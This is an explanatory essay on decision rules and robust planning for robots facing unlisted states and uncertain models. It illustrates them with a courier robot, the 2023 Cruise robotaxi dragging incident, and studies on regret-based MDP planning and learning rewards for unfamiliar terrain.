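Suppose the courier's list leaves out a fourth state, in which the dark patch is a loose tyre rolling down the pavement towards the robot. If the robot crosses at normal speed, it gets out of the way in time. If it creeps, the tyre clips it, and if it waits, the tyre hits it with full force.

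| Act | Firm | Soft | Hole | Rolling object | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 2 | −20 | 4 | −20 | 20 |
| Creep | 7 | 5 | −6 | −10 | −10 | 14 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 | −30 | 34 |

Under maximin, the robot now creeps instead of waiting. It waited before only because waiting had a payoff of 0 in every listed state. So maximin does not always lead to stopping, since a robot can also be harmed while standing still.

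Creeping is still the better choice under minimax regret, but by a smaller margin. The largest regret from creeping rises from 6 to 14, while the largest regret from crossing stays at 20. If the tyre did enough damage to a creeping robot to bring the payoff below −16, the robot would cross.

To apply expected utility, let *u* be the probability of the rolling object, and let the other three states share the rest in their old proportions. A robot that waits because *q* is 0.60 should creep once *u* passes about 4%. A robot that creeps because *q* is 0.30 should cross once *u* passes about 15%. Under info-gap robustness with a requirement of 0, waiting used to be the only act that could not fail. Its expected utility is now −30*u*, so it fails for any *u* above 0.

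### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

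Exponent found that the software had tracked both the pedestrian and the other car accurately. It checked whether either would enter the taxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other, even after their predicted paths became consistent with a collision. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes Cruise staff saying internally that nobody could reasonably have expected such a sequence. He replies that this argument does nothing to prevent the next one. A taxi can slow down when a collision beside it looks likely, without predicting where a struck pedestrian will land.

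After the impact, the software had to choose a fallback based partly on what the taxi had hit and partly on whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right. It had lost the pedestrian's label, but this made no difference because it sensibly treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, including objects it could not classify. However, just before the impact, the lidar detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact.

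The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its fallback for a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on. A camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi stopped only when a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels triggered a mode intended for malfunctions.

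This part of the crash is an imperfect example of a missing state. The root cause Exponent identified was a wrong choice from a list of four impact locations that included the correct one, "front". But none of the four describes a person under the car, which is what made moving so dangerous.

The pullover was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Despite the name, Koopman points out, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He argues that after a collision a vehicle should not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape, because other traffic may hit a stationary car, but it is far worse than staying put when a person is underneath. In the courier's fourth state, standing still harms the robot,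 so neither moving nor stopping is a safe fallback in every state.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). After leaving the dragging out of its first two crash reports, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in a *Consent Order* of September 2024.

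### A state for "something else"

The obvious fix is to add a catch-all state called "something else". The designer then has to assign a payoff to each act in that state without knowing what the thing is.

The catch-all is useful only if its payoffs differ between acts. Giving every act the same bad payoff, say −50, makes no difference to the choice under expected utility or minimax regret, just like the city's reward for every hole found. Under maximin, the lowest payoff becomes −50 for all three acts, so the rule can no longer rank them. To set different payoffs, the designer has to know something about what the state contains. A designer might well give waiting a payoff of 0, as in the original columns, but the example of the rolling tyre shows what is wrong with that.

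With expected utility, the designer can instead work out how bad "something else" would have to be to change the decision. Suppose *q* is 0.05 among the listed states, a value at which the robot crosses, and there is a 5% chance of something else. Creeping then beats crossing only if "something else" is, on average, at least 30 units worse for a crossing robot than for a creeping one. Waiting beats crossing only if the gap between those two acts is at least 147. The designer may find it easier to judge whether a gap that large is plausible than to fill in the payoffs. For the courier robot, whose worst listed result is −30, a gap of 147 would take an unlisted disaster on the scale of the open manhole.

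### Adding a state and keeping the ratios

Once engineers have learned about rolling objects, they can list them by name, but they still have to find a probability for the new state. Ordinary Bayesian updating covers the opposite case. When evidence rules out a state, the remaining states absorb its probability in proportion to their own. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, run this process backwards. The new state takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratio between any two old states *s* and *t* stays the same:

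new *p*(*s*) / new *p*(*t*) = old *p*(*s*) / old *p*(*t*)

For example, with *q* at 0.30, the engineers might give the rolling object a probability of 0.20. They multiply each old probability by 0.8.

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.63 | 0.504 |
| Soft | 0.07 | 0.056 |
| Hole | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| Rolling object | – | 0.200 |

Firm ground is still nine times as likely as soft ground. Expected utility rises from 0.44 to 1.15 for crossing, but falls from 2.96 to 0.37 for creeping and from 0 to −6 for waiting, so the robot switches from creeping to crossing. If the engineers later rule out rolling objects, ordinary updating restores the original probabilities.

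Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preferences. The central condition is that a discovery should not change the ranking of two acts that have the same result as each other in every new state. If the tyre did the robot equal damage whether it crossed or crept, learning about tyres would give it no reason to stop creeping.

The rule doesn't specify how much probability the new state should get. With 0.10 instead of 0.20, the robot would keep creeping. The rule also applies only after somebody has thought of the new state, so it can't help a robot facing its first tyre.

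Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, question whether the ratios should always stay fixed. They imagine someone deciding whether to see a film that may be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. The person may realise that the film could also be a drama, which expands the list, or that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, which refines the list by splitting each possibility in two. According to reverse Bayesianism, if German seemed twice as likely as French before either change, it should still seem twice as likely afterwards.

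Steele and Stefánsson agree that this looks right for the film, and that the rule is arguably sound within Karni and Vierø's model, where new states of this kind exclude the old ones by construction. But they deny that rationality requires it in general. A new idea can change how an agent understands the old possibilities and how they relate to one another, and then there is no clear line between the beliefs that the discovery affects and those that should stay the same.

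The courier robot can run into this problem. Suppose *q* is 0.10, so the robot crosses, but an engineer then realises that a leaking pipe might have darkened the patch. This only refines the list, since the ground is still firm, soft or a hole, with or without a leak. But leaks soften ground and create holes. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a leak at 30%, and the probabilities of firm ground, soft ground and a hole given a leak at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the old figures still hold for patches without a leak, the overall probabilities become about 0.63, 0.21 and 0.16. Firm ground is now only three times as likely as soft ground, so the robot should creep. If the engineer had kept the old ratios, the robot would still cross.

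A defender of the rule could say that the engineer did two things here, first adding leaks to the list and then reasoning from what is known about leaks. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) also divides the change into two stages, in which the agent revises its picture of what is possible and then extends its beliefs to the new picture. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. The practical advice for the robot's engineers is to ask whether a new state is evidence about the old ones, and to keep the ratios only if it isn't.

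### Past surprises as evidence

If a list has often turned out to be incomplete, it is probably still incomplete. Karni and Vierø (2016) build this expectation into their theory. Their decision maker assigns a probability to discovering consequences it cannot yet imagine, and a utility to those consequences, even though they may not exist. They derive both numbers from the decision maker's choices. A robot has no such attitudes until its designer supplies them, so its utility for unknown consequences would reflect how much the designer fears them.

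Records can at least help engineers estimate the probability that a patch is something not on the list. Suppose operators check 2,000 unidentified patches and find 20 that were not on the list at the time, with 12 in the first 500 and 5, 2 and 1 in the next three batches of 500. The overall rate is 1%. But the engineers extended the list after each surprise, so the latest rate, 0.2%, is the better guide, although it rests on a single case. At that rate and a *q* of 0.05, the robot should keep crossing unless crossing unlisted patches is, on average, more than about 790 units worse than creeping.

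The engineers can also work out the payoff each act would have had in the 20 cases. That gives them some payoffs for the catch-all, but 20 mild surprises are weak evidence about a rare disaster. Quinn Emanuel's report describes the San Francisco collision as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in more than five million miles. Cruise later estimated that its software fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

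If such collisions really happened only once in 100 million miles, the chance of one within the first five million was about 5%. Cruise may have been unlucky, or it may have underestimated how often they happen. I am more worried by a third possibility, that the software had many rare faults not on the list. If it had 20, each causing a collision once in 100 million miles, the chance of at least one collision within five million miles was about 63%, and correcting the fault responsible would leave 19 in place. A single rare surprise may therefore be evidence of many others, and an engineer who fixes it shouldn't assume that the list is now complete.

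An agent that knows its list is incomplete might also give up precise probabilities. Karni and Vierø describe a 2010 model by the economist Asen Kochov in which such an agent has a set of probabilities that it narrows as its understanding of the world improves. The courier's designer could let *u* range from 0 to 0.1 and apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. With *q* at 0.60 among the listed states, the lowest expected utilities are −8.32 for crossing, −1.79 for creeping and −3 for waiting, so the robot creeps.

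### Which worst cases can a designer rule out?

If a designer tries to guard against every imaginable possibility, listed or not, every act has a worst case as bad as anyone can imagine. A robot that crosses might break a gas main, and a wall might fall on a robot that waits. A designer who insists on a guaranteed minimum must then forbid every act, including waiting, while one who allows any act whose worst case is no worse than the others' must allow them all. Regret doesn't help, because for each act there is some imaginable disaster that another act would have avoided. Expected utility has a similar problem if the imagined losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units lowers an act's expected utility by 1,000.

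The designer therefore needs limits that hold whatever the object is. Some of these can come from the general knowledge that Marron and colleagues recommend, such as the physics of an impact or the top speed of an electric scooter.

An object can hit the robot only if it moves fast enough to reach it in time. Suppose crossing takes 4 seconds and nothing on the pavement moves faster than about 7 metres per second, the speed of a scooter at 25 km/h. Anything more than 28 metres away when the robot sets off will arrive too late to hit it. If the sensors show 28 clear metres in every direction, the designer can rule out a collision during the crossing. If the robot instead waits a minute for an operator, something could arrive from 420 metres away, which is probably farther than it can see. The longer an act takes, the harder it is to bound what might happen during it, and waiting often takes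 longer than the other options.

The same reasoning applies to the Cruise taxi. Its software last recognised the pedestrian about two seconds before the taxi moved off. A person who has just been hit by two cars can't go far in two seconds, so she had to be close to the taxi or under it. Koopman similarly criticises the taxi for acting as if it had forgotten her.

An object's size limits the damage it can do. A solid steel ball 30 centimetres across has a mass of about 111 kilograms, and at 2 metres per second it carries about 220 joules of energy. If the robot's bumper can absorb 300 joules, no object of that size and speed will wreck the robot unless it is much denser than steel. The designer might then raise the payoff for waiting in front of a rolling object from −30 to −5. The lowest payoff for creeping is still −6 or worse, because of the hole, so a robot following maximin would again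 wait.

An agent's location can rule out some things. For example, bollards keep cars off a pavement, and a locked warehouse keeps out children. But the agent needs an accurate map to rely on these limits. Exponent lists the mislabelled lane edge among the factors that contributed to the taxi's second movement.

Tighter limits make the choice easier but are harder to defend. Dominitz and Manski cite what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, which says that the stronger the assumptions behind a conclusion, the less credible it is. If the designer assumes that nothing on the pavement moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot needs only 8 clear metres before it crosses, but one jogger would prove the assumption wrong. The limit of 7 metres per second requires 28 clear metres, which the robot would rarely have on a crowded pavement.

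## How do the rules carry over from one choice to a whole plan?

A delivery is a series of choices, and each one affects what the robot can do next. A robot that crosses a patch safely reaches the next corner on time, but one that falls into a hole may never get there. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which lists the situations an agent can be in, the acts available in each, the payoff of each act, and the probability that an act leads from one situation to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current situation and act, not on how the agent got there. Planning researchers call the situations "states", but in the courier example a state is what a patch might be. A plan, or policy, gives an act for every situation.

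The best plan comes from working backwards. The value of a situation is the total payoff an agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines it in terms of the situations that may come next:

V(*x*) = max_a [payoff(*x*, *a*) + Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) × V(*y*)]

Here *x* is the current situation and *y* stands for each possible next one. In value iteration, a computer starts with rough values for all situations and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

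Suppose the rest of the courier's route is worth 15 units. A robot that crosses into a hole cannot continue, but one that creeps into a hole always gets out. At a *q* of 0.1, crossing is worth 6.28 + 0.9 × 15 = 19.78 and creeping is worth 5.52 + 15 = 20.52, so the robot should creep. If the route ended at the patch, the robot should cross. With 15 units still to earn, the threshold for crossing falls from 0.146 to about 0.076.

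### Plans for an uncertain model

In an uncertain Markov decision process, the designer doesn't know these probabilities, only a set of models that includes the true one. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) give the example of a treatment plan in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. Probabilities estimated from many patients may not fit a particular patient, who may respond differently for unknown reasons.

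Each of the four rules then selects a plan instead of an act:

- Expected utility gives each model a probability and selects the plan with the highest average payoff across them.
- Maximin selects the plan whose expected payoff under its worst model is highest, which planning researchers call the robust plan.
- Minimax regret compares a plan, in each model, with the best plan for that model, and selects the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.
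- Info-gap robustness starts from a nominal model and a requirement for the total payoff, and selects the plan that meets the requirement under the largest model error.

The robust plan is closer to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule than to Wald's maximin, because it averages over chance outcomes within each model. So it protects the robot against a wrong model but not against unlucky outcomes.

With info-gap robustness, the right act at a patch can depend on what the rest of the route yields. Suppose a delivery must average 15 units. If the known stretches yield 12, the patch has to supply 3, and creeping tolerates the larger error in *q*. If they yield only 9, the patch has to supply 6 and crossing tolerates the larger error, so a robot that is behind on its target takes the greater risk at the same patch.

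To compute a robust plan, the planner adds a worst case to the Bellman equation:

V(*x*) = max_a min_p [payoff(*x*, *a*) + Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) × V(*y*)]

The minimum runs over all the probabilities the set allows for that situation and act. This equation lets the worst case change from one step to the next, which is valid only if the uncertainties at different steps are independent, meaning that what is true at one patch doesn't limit what can be true at another.

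### Red patches and blue patches

Suppose the courier's route crosses one red patch and one blue patch. The designer knows that one colour marks holes and the other marks firm ground, but not which is which. Assume the robot can continue after a hole. If it waits at a patch, an operator carries it past for a payoff of 0.

| Plan | Red is the hole | Blue is the hole | Worst case taken patch by patch |
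|---|---|---|---|
| Cross both | −10 | −10 | −40 |
| Creep over both | 1 | 1 | −12 |
| Wait at both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Creep over red, then cross blue if red was a hole and wait if it was firm | 4 | 7 | −26 |

Crossing both patches scores −20 + 10 = −10 under either hypothesis. The step-by-step calculation gives −40 because it treats each patch as a hole when the robot reaches it, even though the patches cannot both be holes. By that calculation the robot should wait at both patches, but the last plan guarantees a score of 4.

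That plan works because the robot learns from the first patch what the second one is. If the uncertainties were independent, it would learn nothing about the second patch from the first, and the plan could lose 26. So when uncertainties are linked, the best plan may depend on the robot's history as well as its current situation.

A belief-weighted plan can use the same information. If both hypotheses have a probability of one half, the last plan earns 5.5 on average. A common shortcut is to average the models, then plan for the result. In the averaged model, each patch has a 50% chance of being a hole whatever the other one is, so the robot creeps over both and earns 1. To keep the link between the patches, the planner has to treat the robot's current beliefs as part of its situation. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, calls the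 resulting model a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

Links like this are common outside toy examples. Rigter points out that, for a vessel at sea, the current at one spot is evidence about the current nearby. Assuming independence discards that evidence.

Planners still make the assumption because the alternative is hard to compute. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) note in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that, for a general set of models, even finding the worst case for a single fixed plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. They also cite a 2024 proof that essentially only two forms of independence allow a general step-by-step calculation.

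The stricter form lets the probabilities vary separately for every act in every situation. The weaker form, called s-rectangularity, lets them vary separately for each situation but requires one consistent set for all the acts in it. Suppose *q* lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and the robot can call the repair crew. Under the stricter form, creeping guarantees only −0.88 (at a *q* of 0.6) and calling only −1.3 (at a *q* of 0.3), so the robot waits. But *q* cannot have both values at once. A robot that creeps with a probability of 41% and otherwise calls the crew averages about 0.46 for any *q* in the range. The weaker form takes this gain into account, so the best plan may have to choose between acts at random.

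Neither form helps with the coloured patches, because their link runs between situations.

### Regret, one step at a time

Regret is harder to break into steps than a worst payoff, because it compares two whole plans. Rigter and colleagues found an equation that does so for a fixed plan in a single model. Written with payoffs instead of their costs, and for a plan that takes act *a* in situation *x*, it is

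regret(*x*) = gap(*x*, *a*) + Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) × regret(*y*)

gap(*x*, *a*) = V(*x*) − [payoff(*x*, *a*) + Σ_y *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*) × V(*y*)]

The gap is what the agent gives up by taking act *a* now, even if it acts perfectly afterwards. For example, if red is the hole, the best plan is to wait at red and cross blue, for a total of 10. Creeping over red gives up 10 − (−6 + 10) = 6, and creeping over blue gives up another 3. These gaps sum to 9, the difference between the best total of 10 and the total of 1 from creeping over both patches.

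For a set of models, the planner first works out the best values in each model. It then runs value iteration on the gaps, using the worst model at each step. Rigter and colleagues originally said that this gives the exact minimax-regret plan when uncertainties are independent, but Rigter withdrew that claim in a thesis correction. The equation for one plan in one model still holds, but the calculation for a set of models is approximate.

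Calculating regret one step at a time can overstate the regret of a whole plan. Suppose the courier robot must choose between streets A and B, each with one patch that is either firm or a hole, independently of the other. If it takes A and waits at the patch, its largest regret is 10, because no plan can earn more than 10. The step-by-step calculation gives 20 because it treats the patch in street A as a hole at one step and as firm ground at the next. At the junction, the worst model is one in which A has a hole and B is firm, so choosing A gives up 10. At the patch, the worst model is one in which A is firm, so waiting gives up another 10.

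If the robot instead takes A and creeps, its largest regret is 16, and the calculation also gives 16. So the method picks creeping over waiting, although waiting has the smaller maximum regret. A better algorithm is unlikely to fix this without a lot of computation. Rigter cites a 2016 proof by Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow that finding a plan's largest regret is NP-hard even when the uncertainties are independent.

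Linked uncertainties cause a further error. If the worst model can change at every step, the calculated regret of creeping over both coloured patches is 6 + 6 = 12 instead of 9. Rigter and colleagues reduce this error by planning in blocks of *n* steps, called options, within which the model must stay the same. With *n* = 2, one block covers both patches and the calculated regret is 9. Longer blocks rule out more of the impossible combinations of models, and doubling or tripling *n* never raises the calculated maximum regret of the best plan. But the planner must solve an optimization problem for every block, and these problems grow very quickly with *n*.

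### Three tests of regret planning

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. All have linked uncertainties, so the error about independent uncertainties does not affect the results. In the medical problem, a planner chooses among three treatments each day for a patient whose response is unknown. In disaster rescue, an agent crosses a grid knowing only which regions contain swamps and obstacles. In the third problem, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The 12 models for this problem are hourly forecasts of the ocean currents on 1 May 2020, and the glider incurs a penalty for entering shallow water with a strong current.

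The main alternative was an earlier regret method that compares each act only with the best immediate result available in the same situation. It can therefore favor a first step that has a good immediate result but leads to worse results later. Each plan's score is its largest regret across the models divided by the worst method's largest regret on the same problem, so lower scores are better and 1 is the worst possible.

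| Problem | New method, *n* = 1 | New method, *n* = 2 | New method, *n* = 3 | Short-sighted method, *n* = 1 | Short-sighted method, *n* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.596 | 0.538 | 0.497 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| Disaster rescue | 0.576 | 0.340 | 0.297 | 0.840 | 0.521 |
| Underwater glider | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.813 | 0.696 |

Longer blocks helped in every problem, most of all in disaster rescue, where the score fell by almost half (lower is better). On the medical problem, average computing time rose from 5 seconds with one-step blocks to 21 with two-step blocks and 78 with three-step blocks.

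The comparison also included robust plans, plans for the averaged model, and the best of the plans that are optimal for one of the models. The new method generally had lower maximum regret than these, but robust plans are not designed to minimise maximum regret, so the result is weaker evidence against robust planning than it seems.

The closest competitor was an exact search among plans that always take the same act in the same situation. It did well on small problems but found no medical plan within the 600-second limit. The new method did better than this search once its blocks were longer, because plans within a block can also depend on how many steps have passed.

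Rigter and colleagues then evaluated the plans on 100 further models for each problem. The three-step version scored 0.625 on the medical problem, against 0.870 for the one-step short-sighted method. The scores were 0.348 against 0.826 in disaster rescue and 0.652 against 0.849 with the glider. The new glider models were blends of the original forecasts with a little noise added, so they were only a mild test of how well the plan works in sea conditions unlike those in the original forecasts.

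### Plans that aim for a target

In this field, robust satisficing is the approach closest to info-gap robustness. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) set out the general framework in *Robust Satisficing*, in which the decision maker accepts a target below the best predicted result in return for a plan that withstands more uncertainty. Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to Markov decision processes in *Robust Satisficing MDPs* because, they argue, robust plans are often too conservative and a guaranteed worst case gives little idea of how well a plan will perform.

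As in info-gap analysis, the designer chooses a requirement *r* and has a nominal model. The difference is that the requirement is soft. A plan may fall short of it, but only in proportion to how wrong the model is:

expected payoff under a model ≥ *r* − *k* × (distance of that model from the nominal one)

This must hold for every model, and the designer picks the plan with the smallest *k*.

The two methods can disagree about a single patch. Suppose the nominal estimate is 0.05, the requirement is 5.5, and distance is measured by the error in *q*. Crossing meets the requirement until the estimate is too low by 0.077, and creeping only until it is too low by 0.052, so crossing is better by info-gap robustness. But if the patch is certainly a hole, crossing falls 25.5 units short and creeping 11.5. The smallest possible *k* is about 26.8 for crossing and 12.1 for creeping, so creeping is better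 by robust satisficing.

Robust satisficing thus addresses the complaint that info-gap analysis treats a narrow failure and a disaster alike. But it also lets remote possibilities influence the choice again. In this example, a *q* of 1 determines both values of *k*, although the estimate is 0.05. A designer with a long record of similar patches might reasonably prefer the info-gap answer.

Ruan and colleagues report that their plans were competitive with those of other models, both on average and at chosen percentiles of the results. They also found that their algorithm scaled well compared with a leading commercial solver.

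### Choosing among equally robust plans

Robust planning can leave a better plan tied with a worse one, just as maximin ranks waiting and edging around a patch equally. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes breaking such ties by choosing, among the plans with the best worst case, one that no other plan dominates across the set of models. The paper proves that such a plan always exists when the uncertainties in different situations are independent.

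The algorithm first finds all the plans with the best worst case. If several remain, it keeps those that do best under the most favourable model. If there is still a tie, it compares how fast each plan's payoff changes as the probabilities move away from the two extremes.

Abate and colleagues tested the first two steps on grids where an agent sometimes slips and stays where it is. In each direction the agent could choose between an act with a fixed chance of slipping and one whose chance lay somewhere between a lower figure and that fixed one, so the second act could be better but not worse. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing Markov decision processes, tends to keep whichever act it reads first. On a grid with 10,000 situations, it chose the better act in about 21% of them when the designer had listed that act second and in 85% when it was listed first. With the extra step, it chose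 the better act in all of them. When the better act was listed second, the extra step raised the computing time from about 49 to 54 seconds.

This correction does not worsen the robot's worst-case result. But it does not make a robust plan less cautious in general, because it rules out plans with even a slightly lower guarantee, including those that would ordinarily do much better.

### What the plans cost to compute

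| Plan | What the planner must compute | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the averaged model | One ordinary Markov decision process | Lowest, but it loses the links between uncertainties |
| Belief-weighted plan | A process whose situations include the robot's beliefs | Grows with the number of beliefs the robot might come to hold |
| Robust plan, independent uncertainties | A worst case at every update | Often close to that of an ordinary process |
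| Robust plan, linked uncertainties | A worst case across whole routes | NP-hard in general |
| Minimax-regret plan | The best plan for every model, then the largest shortfall | NP-hard even with independent uncertainties |
| Info-gap plan | A series of robust plans | A small multiple of the cost of one robust plan |

Robust planning with independent uncertainties now takes much less computation. Under s-rectangularity, each update requires finding a worst case over all the acts in a situation together, which earlier planners did with general-purpose software. Ho and colleagues break this into small problems, each of which involves finding the smallest change to one act's probabilities that lowers the act's value to a given level. For several common kinds of probability set, their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often slower than ordinary planning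 by only a logarithmic factor, which grows very slowly with problem size. An earlier method by Derman and colleagues was almost as fast as ordinary planning, but its worst-case "probabilities" could be negative or fail to add up to 1, so its plans could be too cautious.

The same progress helps in computing an info-gap plan. The planner picks an error size, computes the robust plan for it, and checks whether the guaranteed payoff meets the requirement. If it does, the planner tries a larger error, and if not, a smaller one. If each try halves the remaining range of error sizes, ten tries locate the largest tolerable error to within about a thousandth of the starting range.

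These savings all depend on independence, so a designer who wants them may choose the wrong model. On the route with the coloured patches, a fast robust planner would advise the robot to wait twice. With only two hypotheses, the designer could instead list the possible plans, score each one under both hypotheses and find the plan that guarantees 4. For a route with many patches and many possible links, blocks of a few steps are a compromise, provided that the most important uncertainties fall within the same block.

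## What did planners do when they met terrain or roads absent from their training?

A robust planner can work without precise probabilities, but it needs a payoff for every situation. On unfamiliar ground, a robot may lack the payoff too, because its designer never anticipated that ground. Between 2017 and 2021, three experiments tested whether cautious planning helps with unfamiliar terrain and roads. They relied mostly on simulation and predate today's vision-language models.

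### Terrain without a payoff

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive over dirt and grass to a target. She writes a reward function, a formula that gives the payoff for each square the robot enters, and tests it on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot is then used on maps where 5% of the squares are lava. Alice forgot about lava, so her formula doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the formula literally may drive through it.

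The proposed solution is to treat Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a formula if it produces good behaviour on the training map, judged by her true payoffs:

P(formula | true payoffs) ∝ exp(*β* × average true payoff of the behaviour the formula produces in training)

The number *β* represents how good Alice is at writing formulas. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true payoffs. Because the training map has no lava, the robot would behave the same way there whether Alice valued a lava square at −10 or at 10. Her formula therefore supports both values equally, so the robot learns much about dirt and grass but remains unsure about lava.

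If the robot averages over the possible payoffs, this uncertainty doesn't change its plan. Suppose a short route crosses two lava squares and has a payoff of −6 before counting the lava, while a detour around the lava has a payoff of −10. Lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 per square, with equal probability. The average is 0, so the robot takes the short route, as it would if it knew that lava was harmless.

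Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible reward functions and choose the route with the highest worst-case total across the sample. The short route could total −26, so the robot takes the detour. This is the maximin rule applied to reward functions rather than states.

A defender of expected utility could reply that averaging is right if lava is as likely to help as to harm. On this view, the mistake is assuming the two are equally likely, which few designers would do for a glowing surface they had never seen. But the robot has only Alice's formula and its prior, and neither includes the judgement that such a surface is more likely to harm unless someone adds it.

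The experiment had four versions. In the first, the robot could sense lava but had no reliable payoff for it. In the second, two sensors whose readings had always matched during training gave different readings for lava, one registering it as grass and the other as the target. In the last two, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no sensor for lava. In one of these, Alice fitted her payoffs directly to the measurements. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target, then assigned payoffs to its labels.

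Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a bar chart to show the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and gave no percentages in the text. The cautious robot largely avoided lava in the first three versions, unlike the robot that took the formula literally. With the classifier, every method did much worse. The classifier labelled each square before the robot assessed its payoff, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target, and caution about payoffs gives much less protection when a percept is mislabelled.

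### The choice of zero

Using maximin on reward functions creates another problem because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose two routes are equally good except that one crosses one lava square and the other crosses three. Lava is worth either −3 or 2 per square. One designer scores a route without lava as 0, and another scores the route with three lava squares as 0.

| Scale | Route | Score if lava is worth −3 | Score if lava is worth 2 | Lowest score |
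|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava scores 0 | One square | −3 | 2 | −3 |
| No lava scores 0 | Three squares | −9 | 6 | −9 |
| Three squares score 0 | One square | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Three squares score 0 | Three squares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The routes differ by the same amount on both scales, but maximin picks the route with one lava square on the first scale and the route with three on the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximin chooses an act that scores 0 under every reward function unless some other act scores above 0 under all of them.

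The city's reward for finding holes exposed the same weakness in maximin, which violates Milnor's column linearity axiom. Minimax regret doesn't have this problem. On both scales, the largest regret is 4 for one square and 6 for three, so the choice is one square.

The researchers compared three reference points. The first gives the robot's starting position a score of 0, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. The second gives a score of 0 to the average mix of terrain the robot would meet in training, so it looks for routes with a similar mix. The third subtracts a measure of how much reward the whole map offers under each reward function:

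reference score = log Σ exp(total reward of a route), summed over all routes

If one route is much better than all the others, this reference score is close to that route's total, and the comparison resembles minimax regret.

The second reference point worked best in a preliminary test. The researchers think this was because the robot could usually find a route on the new map similar to those in training. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation, since a robot that moves from a lawn to a building site, for example, may have no familiar route to imitate. They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step made the planner more robust than taking it once for the whole route.

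### Averages that avoided the mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) presents a method in which a robot learns payoffs by watching a person drive, then plans with a single set of them, fixed before it sets out. This takes less computation than planning with many sets at once. In a simulated village, the person drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. The robot then had to navigate areas that included mud.

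The method considers four possible payoffs for each terrain (−2, −1, 0 and 1), which makes 64 combinations for the three terrains. It calculates how probable each combination is given the demonstrations, then measures the uncertainty about each terrain's payoff by its entropy, scaled from 0 (the payoff is certain) to 1 (all four values are equally probable). If the entropy reaches a threshold, the robot assumes the lowest payoff, −2. Otherwise it uses the average.

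The entropy threshold was 0.99, which is hard to reach. Probabilities of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20% for the four values give an entropy of only 0.979. The entropy for mud was 0.981 when the robot started with no preference between terrains (a uniform prior) and 0.797 when it started with some information about which terrains were better (an informed prior). In the reported runs, the robot therefore used average payoffs for mud and never applied the rule of assuming the worst.

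The averages were still low enough to discourage driving through mud. They were −0.69 with the uniform prior and −1.25 with the informed one, each below the corresponding payoff for grass. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, is a standard way to learn payoffs from demonstrations. It left mud at its starting value of 0, higher than the −0.30 it had learned for grass. Ellis and colleagues ran each method five times in each of three scenarios.

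| Method | Share of path in mud (scenarios 1, 2, 3) | Path length (scenarios 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 20.9%, 0%, 0% | 335.8, 436.0, 454.6 |
| Informed prior | 6.2%, 0%, 0% | 343.4, 431.0, 492.6 |
| Maximum entropy | 31.2%, 17.2%, 89.9% | 327.0, 267.2, 465.0 |

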